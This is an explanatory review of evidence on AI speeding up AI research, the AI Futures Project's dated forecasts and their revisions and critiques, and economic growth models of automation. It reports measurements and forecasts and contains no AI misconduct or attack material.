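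In a share-sale filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Expectations matter because benchmark scores reflect research that people did months earlier. However, Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. The announcement is evidence of what the company believes, but it gives outsiders no new data.

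### Trials with software developers

The most rigorous method is to randomly assign when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a 20% cut.

That trial tested models that are now very old, so its 19% slowdown is almost no evidence about AI today. Its more lasting result is that the developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84.

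METR's follow-up found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that required them to do some tasks without it. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because once the most dependent users refuse to work without AI, a trial mainly measures its effect on the people it helps least.

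### What staff report

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher figures. Heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) quoted in a LessWrong thread started by wunan. A survey in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4x.

METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk. METR criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the April question was and how long people spent answering it. These gaps are serious because people could take a question about productivity to mean the speed of their coding, the amount they produce or the value of their work.

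METR (2026) surveyed people directly about how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. When METR looked at what some respondents had published, the highest estimates seemed overstated.

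Counts of output don't depend on people's memory, but they can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's code output rose about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa, whose team introduced METR's time horizons, infers from this that AI probably made researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and AI could not speed up the other half. If every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, code output could at most double, so an eightfold rise suggests that AI also helped with the other work. But code now takes so little effort to write that people also write more of it to test weaker ideas, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

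### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's report is the best evidence against a general acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code by October 2026, but the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and investment in its organisation.

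In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave no measurement, and his remark is compatible with the October finding, because a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its progress steady as ideas get harder to find. In August, Anthropic similarly called its models a key factor in keeping up a pace that had first increased for other reasons.

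OpenAI's evidence is mostly about activity. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, and that it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. dprkay reads one of the paper's graphs as showing that AI use by the OpenAI researchers who use it most doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

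### Why the figures differ

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Time taken on programming tasks | 0.84 times as fast |
| METR's follow-up | Time taken on programming tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, March 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 2 times |
| Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 4 times |
| Informal reports at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Self-reported uplift | about 12 times |
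| METR's assessment, autumn 2026 | Pace of gains in benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Pace of gains in an internal index | no significant change |

Some of these figures are compatible. By Cotra's reasoning, a company whose researchers are 4 times as productive might progress less than twice as fast, because its experiments still need chips. Their dates also matter, since the best models of autumn 2026 can do tasks dozens of times longer than the best models of early 2025 could.

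The remaining differences come from the methods. A randomized trial can show that AI caused a change, but only for the people who agree to take part and the tasks they bring. A survey can cover all of a researcher's work, including work nobody could put in a trial, but it relies on people to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. If Anthropic's staff overestimate as much as the developers did in 2025, their estimate of 4 should be about 2.7, though nobody has checked whether the error is still that size. A benchmark trend measures the most important result, better models, but it also includes the effects of hiring, new training methods and luck.

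A company could combine the strengths of these methods by limiting AI use for randomly chosen whole teams over several months and comparing their research results with those of other teams. Doing so could put the company behind its competitors, and no AI company has published such an experiment.

### From well-specified tasks to open-ended research

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR calls the link to broader ability uncertain. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning works much better for benchmarks with checkable answers than for tasks like choosing a new research direction, where results may take months to appear. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but more slowly at the judgement that research requires. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so they reveal less and less about the best models.

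AI can speed up research without good judgement as long as people choose the experiments and AI carries them out, which seems to be what happens now. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

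Tadepalli's formula for research that people and AI share gives a rough check on an uplift of 10. To reach that uplift, AI would have to do at least 90% of the tasks if no task can substitute for another, but only about 60% at the elasticity of substitution he uses. AI companies could test Cotra's estimate by recording how researchers spent their time before AI tools existed and how much of that work they still do themselves.

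## Dated forecasts from simulation: AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project forecasts dates with a simulation that combines performance trends, a model of the feedback loop and estimates of uplift. Its forecasters choose a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity, such as how fast time horizons grow, and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. They then adjust the result by judgement. In August 2026, for example, 70% of the runs with Brendan Halstead's settings produced an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was too confident and lowered the probability to 60%.

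### A scenario set in its most likely year

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the field, with rivals three to nine months behind. Its agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025 and begin to automate coding in early 2026. During 2027, the company goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

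In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that the group wanted to fill that gap. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted US export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

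AI 2027 takes its title from the single year its forecast considered most likely for the arrival of superintelligence, which is different from the median. Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive that year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because a technology can arrive decades later than expected but not before today.

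When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they meant what they now call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the group's forecasts seem to have changed more than they had. The group was partly to blame, because it had not reported its medians prominently and had added a note about the most likely year to the scenario's website only in November 2025.

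### Three stages from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's forecasting models in December 2025 with a single model that has three stages.

**Automating coding.** The model starts from METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo guessed three years, at 80% reliability. It then allows for slower growth in chips and staff, which delays the Automated Coder's arrival, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward.

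It also allows each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, whether today's horizon is an hour or a week. When Kokotajlo replaced this kind of growth with a steady exponential, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a steady doubling time of about 4 months, the date was 2030.

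**Automating research judgement.** Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up experiments very quickly, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on. Progress then depends on "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher.

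Its length depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, and on how quickly that taste improves. The group estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, because a system can go from average to expert quickly at one skill and slowly at another.

**The acceleration that follows.** AI researchers with better taste get more from each experiment, including experiments on how to improve taste, but good ideas also get harder to find. The group asks which effect is stronger if the company's chip supply and coding ability stay fixed. In the models behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, five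 doublings take 11 months under the old assumption and 30 months under the new one.

The doublings get faster in 38% of the December simulations. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for this stage than for the earlier ones, because hardly anyone has studied the process it describes.

### Why the dates moved later

With Lifland's median settings, one of the *AI 2027* models gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The December model gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

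| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
| Chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| Research needs chips for experiments as well as labour | 1 year later |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year later |

Most of this change came from rethinking the model rather than from disappointing news about AI. The largest item partly corrected mistakes in the old model, which implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help researchers in the years before full automation.

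### The uplift forecast

The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method that extrapolates coding uplift instead. An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The wait is then

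months = d × log₂((threshold − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

where d is the time the excess takes to double. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the threshold at 20 and d at 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Threshold | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
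| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends least on the choice of threshold. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where plausible thresholds differ far more. But the method depends on a reliable doubling time, and the evidence for one is poor. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

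The authors argue that staff exaggerating how much AI speeds them up doesn't distort the doubling time, as long as the exaggeration isn't growing. That is true if staff always overstate the excess over 1, their speed without AI, by the same proportion. But if they overstate their whole speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the first survey figure of 1.25 becomes 0.83. AI would then have been slowing them down at the start, so there would be no excess to double.

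The August update also added a forecasting method based on revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the leading company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also rises when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers.

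Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three. He and his co-authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views.

### Four revisions in a year

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
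|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The April forecasts moved earlier mainly because AI was improving at coding faster than the group had expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. This change removed 1.6 doublings and accounts for more than six months of his revision.

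The authors described the August change as slight. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than in the simple uplift calculation, partly because AI's help with research makes uplift grow faster over time in the full model. The forecasters differed most about how late the Automated Coder could arrive. Kokotajlo and Halstead each put a 10% chance on its arrival before January 2027, and Lifland put the same chance on its arrival before June 2027. The dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

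Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, but from November 2020 to January 2026 it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland's moved much more in those later years, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, before he pushed it back to 2035.

### The November forecast

In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They say the biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

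They used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
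| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can keep accelerating | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and a mistake in its figures could shift several of these dates together.

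The February date looks much too early. It comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November, and those runs were very unlikely under the model. A surprise that large could mean that the model was wrong about how research works, or that the 1.7 is too high. If the model was wrong, its most extreme runs may be a poor guide to what happens next. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

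The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it said the modelling might contain errors. It had reached no firm conclusion about why its earlier model had failed.

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August ones assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before August, the group hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for a slowdown, so some of the change in dates since then may come from a clearer definition. The group wants a slowdown and calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

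### Grading AI 2027

The scenario contained enough numerical predictions to be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace for each one, and found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. More data raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and by August it was 70–90%, depending on how the measures were combined.

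| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |

Progress on time horizons was slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model, but only 66% as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The largest training run had probably not grown since early 2025. Some of the scenario's 2026 events also did not happen. China has not visibly merged its AI companies' projects into one, and AI companies' security is worse than the authors expected.

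In *AI 2027*, the step from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends at 33 months. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's speed, the step begins at 32 months and ends at 51, so it runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

This calculation treats all the measures as about equally important, but a company's valuation is weak evidence of when AI will automate research. The most relevant measure, AI's effect on the speed of research, was far behind schedule in the August grading. In November, the same group concluded from METR's report that this measure was five months ahead. AI progress may have sped up sharply in between, but a swing that large also shows how uncertain estimates of this effect still are.

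### Criticism of the model

The most detailed early criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), who objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the original models had very little empirical support, especially for time horizons that grow faster than exponentially. Several curves can fit the same few years of data but reach an Automated Coder years apart, so the date depends largely on which curve the forecaster chooses. titotal thought most of the objections also applied to a revised version from June 2025.

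Lifland agreed with titotal that a graph the group had publicised did not represent a typical run of the model, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He also conceded that the number of parameters chosen by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecasts. But he argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it is also a judgement, and usually a worse one. Even without the faster-than-exponential growth, he got more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

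titotal was right that the model could not supply a precise date, as the five-year revision in December showed. Lifland's defence has also held up well, however. The possibility he wanted people to take seriously, very capable AI researchers by about 2027, looks more likely now than it did when they argued about it.

Newer criticism concerns how much the group has inferred from METR's report. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. If AI caused half of the acceleration at Anthropic instead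 of 80%, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.4, and the filtered model would keep much slower runs.

He also doubts the uplift that staff report. By his calculation, if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into an uplift of only 1.3. This figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full uplift must be higher, but it would have to be much higher to reach seven.

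Davidson is also less confident than the group that progress will keep accelerating, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These disagreements about AI research are fairly small, but Tadepalli's other objection is more serious for the forecast of TED-AI. An AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from law, medicine or engineering before it could beat the experts there, and collecting that data could take years. The AI Futures Project has called its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is considerably stronger than the case for TED-AI in the same year.

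## Growth models in which automation brings very fast growth

A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would make people richer only if the economy could turn its discoveries into goods and services. Under standard growth theory, this could happen very quickly. In most textbook models, growth stays slow mainly because companies can build more machines but not more workers, and sufficiently capable AI and robots would remove that limit.

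Korinek divides economic history by which input to production was scarce. In farming societies it was land, because populations grew whenever there was enough food, while in industrial societies it has been labour. If machines can do people's work, companies will be able to add labour by building more machines, just as they now add equipment.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Suppose an economy's annual output is worth a third of its capital, and each year it invests 25% of that output and loses 5% of its capital to wear. Capital grows by 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 3.3%, in the first year. If labour and technology never change and capital has a weight of one third in the Cobb-Douglas formula, each further machine adds less output than the last. Growth stops when output has fallen to a fifth of capital, because investment then only replaces what wears out. By then capital has more than doubled,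 but output has risen by only 29%.

If machines can do everything that workers do, building a second copy of all the machines doubles output. Output is then qK, where K is capital and q is the amount that a unit of capital produces in a year. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the growth rate for this case:

growth = saving rate × q − depreciation rate

Growth no longer fades as capital accumulates, but it isn't necessarily fast. With 5% depreciation, the formula gives:

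| Output per unit of capital (q) | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 65% |

The top left figure is only slightly higher than growth in rich countries today, so explosive growth requires more than full automation. Capital also has to become about four times as productive, or people have to save much more.

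Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate depends on a high investment rate. Latham-Proença explains that they set q at 0.5 and depreciation at 10%, and that households in their model respond to high returns by investing 56% of output. If those households invested 25%, the fully automated economy would grow by 2.5% a year. With 25% of output invested and 5% depreciation, q would have to be 0.92 to produce 18% growth.

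### The cost of replacing a worker

Capital could become much more productive if a machine that replaces a worker is cheap. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) roughly estimate that chips with the computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000, assuming the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The US economy has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or $424,000 per worker, so adding an artificial worker would cost far less than the capital the economy already has for each human worker.

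At that price, they calculate, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if people saved at least 20% of output. Their formula ignores depreciation. Solving it for q and then subtracting 5% depreciation gives the growth rate at other prices, with 25% saving:

| Cost of the hardware that replaces one worker | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 2.5% |
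| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 76% |

A tenfold error in the cost is therefore the difference between ordinary and explosive growth. The $15,000 figure assumes AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and it excludes the cost of a robot body for physical work, but it also assumes chips never get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also found that delays of a few years in putting investment to use would reduce growth only slightly.

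Technical progress can raise q too. If q starts at one third and rises by 2% a year, it takes 55 years to reach 1, the level at which the economy grows by 20% a year. If it rises by 10% a year, it takes 12 years. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), companies have a strong reason to make q rise faster, because better machines are the most profitable thing to invent once labour no longer limits output. Growth then keeps accelerating instead of settling at a high rate.

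Trammell and Korinek's review, a version of which appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, also considers land and other natural resources, which nobody can manufacture. These account for less than 5% of income today. If they have a fixed weight of 5% in production and machines do everything else, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology, so 1% technical progress gives 20% growth. If labour is also fixed and capital's weight is one third, the multiple is only 1.5. Growth would be lower if resources became scarcer relative to machines and took a larger share of income. However, human energy use is still less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, so energy is unlikely to impose a hard physical limit soon.

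### Robots that build robots

For a robot, q is the number of robots' worth of output it produces in a year. Suppose that each robot, with its share of the factories, mines and power stations it needs, produces enough in a year to cover its own replacement cost. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock of robots grows by 95% a year and about 800-fold in a decade. If they reinvest a quarter and consume the rest, it grows by 20% a year and sixfold in a decade.

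The rate depends on the whole supply chain. If a factory assembled a robot in an hour but its chips came from a plant that took three years to build, the assembly time would be a poor guide to q. Latham-Proença says there is no credible estimate of q for an automated economy of robots, data centres, mines and power systems, so he uses the 18% from Korinek and Suh.

Very fast industrial growth also might not raise consumption much. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can build more robots but consumer goods still need human labour. If capital has a weight of one third in making those goods, a stock of robots that grows by 20% a year raises consumption by 6.7% a year. If labour and capital are harder to substitute than in Cobb-Douglas, consumption growth eventually slows to the rate at which technology makes the remaining workers more productive.

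Automation of this kind might not need a sudden breakthrough. Wages rise as an economy grows, so a machine that costs more today than the worker it would replace may be worth building later. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will eventually pay for itself if machines that can do all work are possible, however expensive they are. This is a good argument that very fast growth could come at some point, but it gives no reason to expect it in the next ten years.

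### Automation one task at a time

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in 2019 how automation could continue for centuries without speeding up growth. In their model, production needs many tasks, which are poor substitutes for one another. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on those that remain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and plenty of capital, automating 1% of the remaining tasks every year makes output grow by about 2% a year, close to what rich countries have experienced.

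The same model allows much faster growth if automation speeds up. To grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to automate about 12% of the remaining tasks each year. The stock of machines would also have to grow fast enough to do them. Korinek and Suh showed that if automation outpaces the building of machines, capital becomes the scarce input, and the economy behaves as if it were already fully automated. Growth then depends on saving and on q again, even while people still have jobs.

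Latham-Proença estimates how fast the economy would grow if automation stopped partway. He starts from 2% growth today and takes 18% as the rate at full automation. If machines do three quarters of the work that people now do, growth reaches 12.1%, and if they do half, it reaches 7.7%. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, as in Cobb-Douglas. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people limit output more, and growth is slower.

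### Automated research

The other route to fast growth is to automate the production of ideas, but this probably would not be enough on its own. The returns to research, r, are only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, much lower than for software or chips. At that value, research effort must increase 8.7-fold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Output funds research, so higher output allows more research. When technology doubles, output doubles immediately, then rises further as people save part of the gain and build more capital. If capital has a weight of α in production, output rises by a total factor of 2^(1/(1−α)) once investment has had time to catch up.

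| Weight of capital (α) | Rise in output when technology doubles | Rise in research needed | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, roughly today's | 2.8 times | 8.7 times | Slows down |
| 0.68 | 8.7 times | 8.7 times | Stays steady |
| 0.95, all work automated but land fixed | about a million times | 8.7 times | Accelerates |

Growth accelerates if r + α is above 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones found the general form of this condition, and both reviews use a version of it. It shows how the two kinds of automation reinforce each other. Automated production gives research a much larger budget, and automated research makes the machines more productive. Trammell and Korinek consider automating production the more reliable of the two routes because it makes acceleration possible even though ideas get much harder to find.

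Automated research could still cause a large temporary burst of progress. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling every ten months. Such a burst could also produce the robots needed to automate production, so automated research might start the acceleration even if it could not sustain it.

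Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which automating part of research slows growth. A company that invents something profits until a competitor invents something better, so if automated research makes inventions obsolete within weeks, companies have less reason to pay for them. This objection seems weaker in practice, because AI would also make inventions much cheaper, and governments could pay for research themselves. A more serious difficulty is that some knowledge comes only from making and using things. If AI researchers need data from real factories and customers, progress can't get far ahead of the economy that supplies the data.

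### A century of technology in a decade

How much research would it take to fit a century of progress into ten years? MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade. They get this figure in two steps:

1. Progress has to become ten times faster. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so this takes about 21.5 times as much effort, not 10.
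2. Ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Effort normally grows by about 4% a year to keep progress steady, so it now has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years, that is another 29-fold increase.

Human research effort would grow about 1.5-fold in that time. In the paper's conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. By the paper's formula, this would bring more than 300 years of progress. The scenario assumes no further growth in training runs and no software feedback loop, but it does assume that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold every year. If those improvements stopped after three years, effort would still rise about 16,000-fold, far more than 600-fold.

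The bigger doubt is whether so much thinking would be useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold. They argue that AI could reuse old data, run simulations and design much better experiments, and that fields such as mathematics and computer science could progress fast enough to make up for slow ones. That last argument is weak for economic growth, since a thousand years of progress in mathematics would not make up for a shortage of houses or medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

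The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the formula. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers one suggested by Trammell, in which the rate of progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, because more and more of the work has to wait for earlier results. A 10 million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find. Progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade, so if effort grows steadily, the decade brings about 70 years of progress in total, and less if ideas do get harder to find. Both formulas still give an enormous acceleration, so the paper's conclusion that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not is reasonable if AI can replace human researchers.

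A century of technological progress in a decade would not automatically mean explosive economic growth. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" defines a century of progress by its usual effect on productivity, which is growth of about 1.25% a year, so progress ten times as fast would mean productivity growth of about 12.5% a year. The paper expects an "industrial explosion" to follow, in which physical production also expands much faster, and that requires robots as well as ideas.

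### Simulated economies

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) combines these mechanisms in one simulation. Investors pay for chips and AI research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. This feedback can make growth accelerate, but the model also includes constraints on growth, such as tasks that are hard to substitute, the cost of expanding investment quickly, limited energy, and the heat that very large amounts of computing would release. These constraints may substantially change how AI and the economy develop.

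Users can run the model under different scenarios, and its growth rates are only as reliable as each scenario's assumptions. The model's weakest part is probably the link from effective compute to automation, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to automate a given share of the economy.

A newer model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by assuming the pace of automation. The paper, written for Anthropic, works out how three different paths for AI would affect the US economy by the start of 2030, but gives no probabilities.

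| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people actually use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
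| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The model leaves out advances in robotics, so AI affects only office and professional work. Faster research also contributes very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. According to the paper, this figure is probably too low, because new ideas in the model don't improve AI.

Growth of 15.4% comes instead from a one-time shift in which AI goes from doing a small fraction of the economy's work to doing 30% in under four years. Erdil and Besiroglu had listed this as a separate way to get explosive growth. Such growth can end as suddenly as it began. Cognitive occupations account for 62% of US employment, so without robots AI would run out of new work to take over, and growth would slow.

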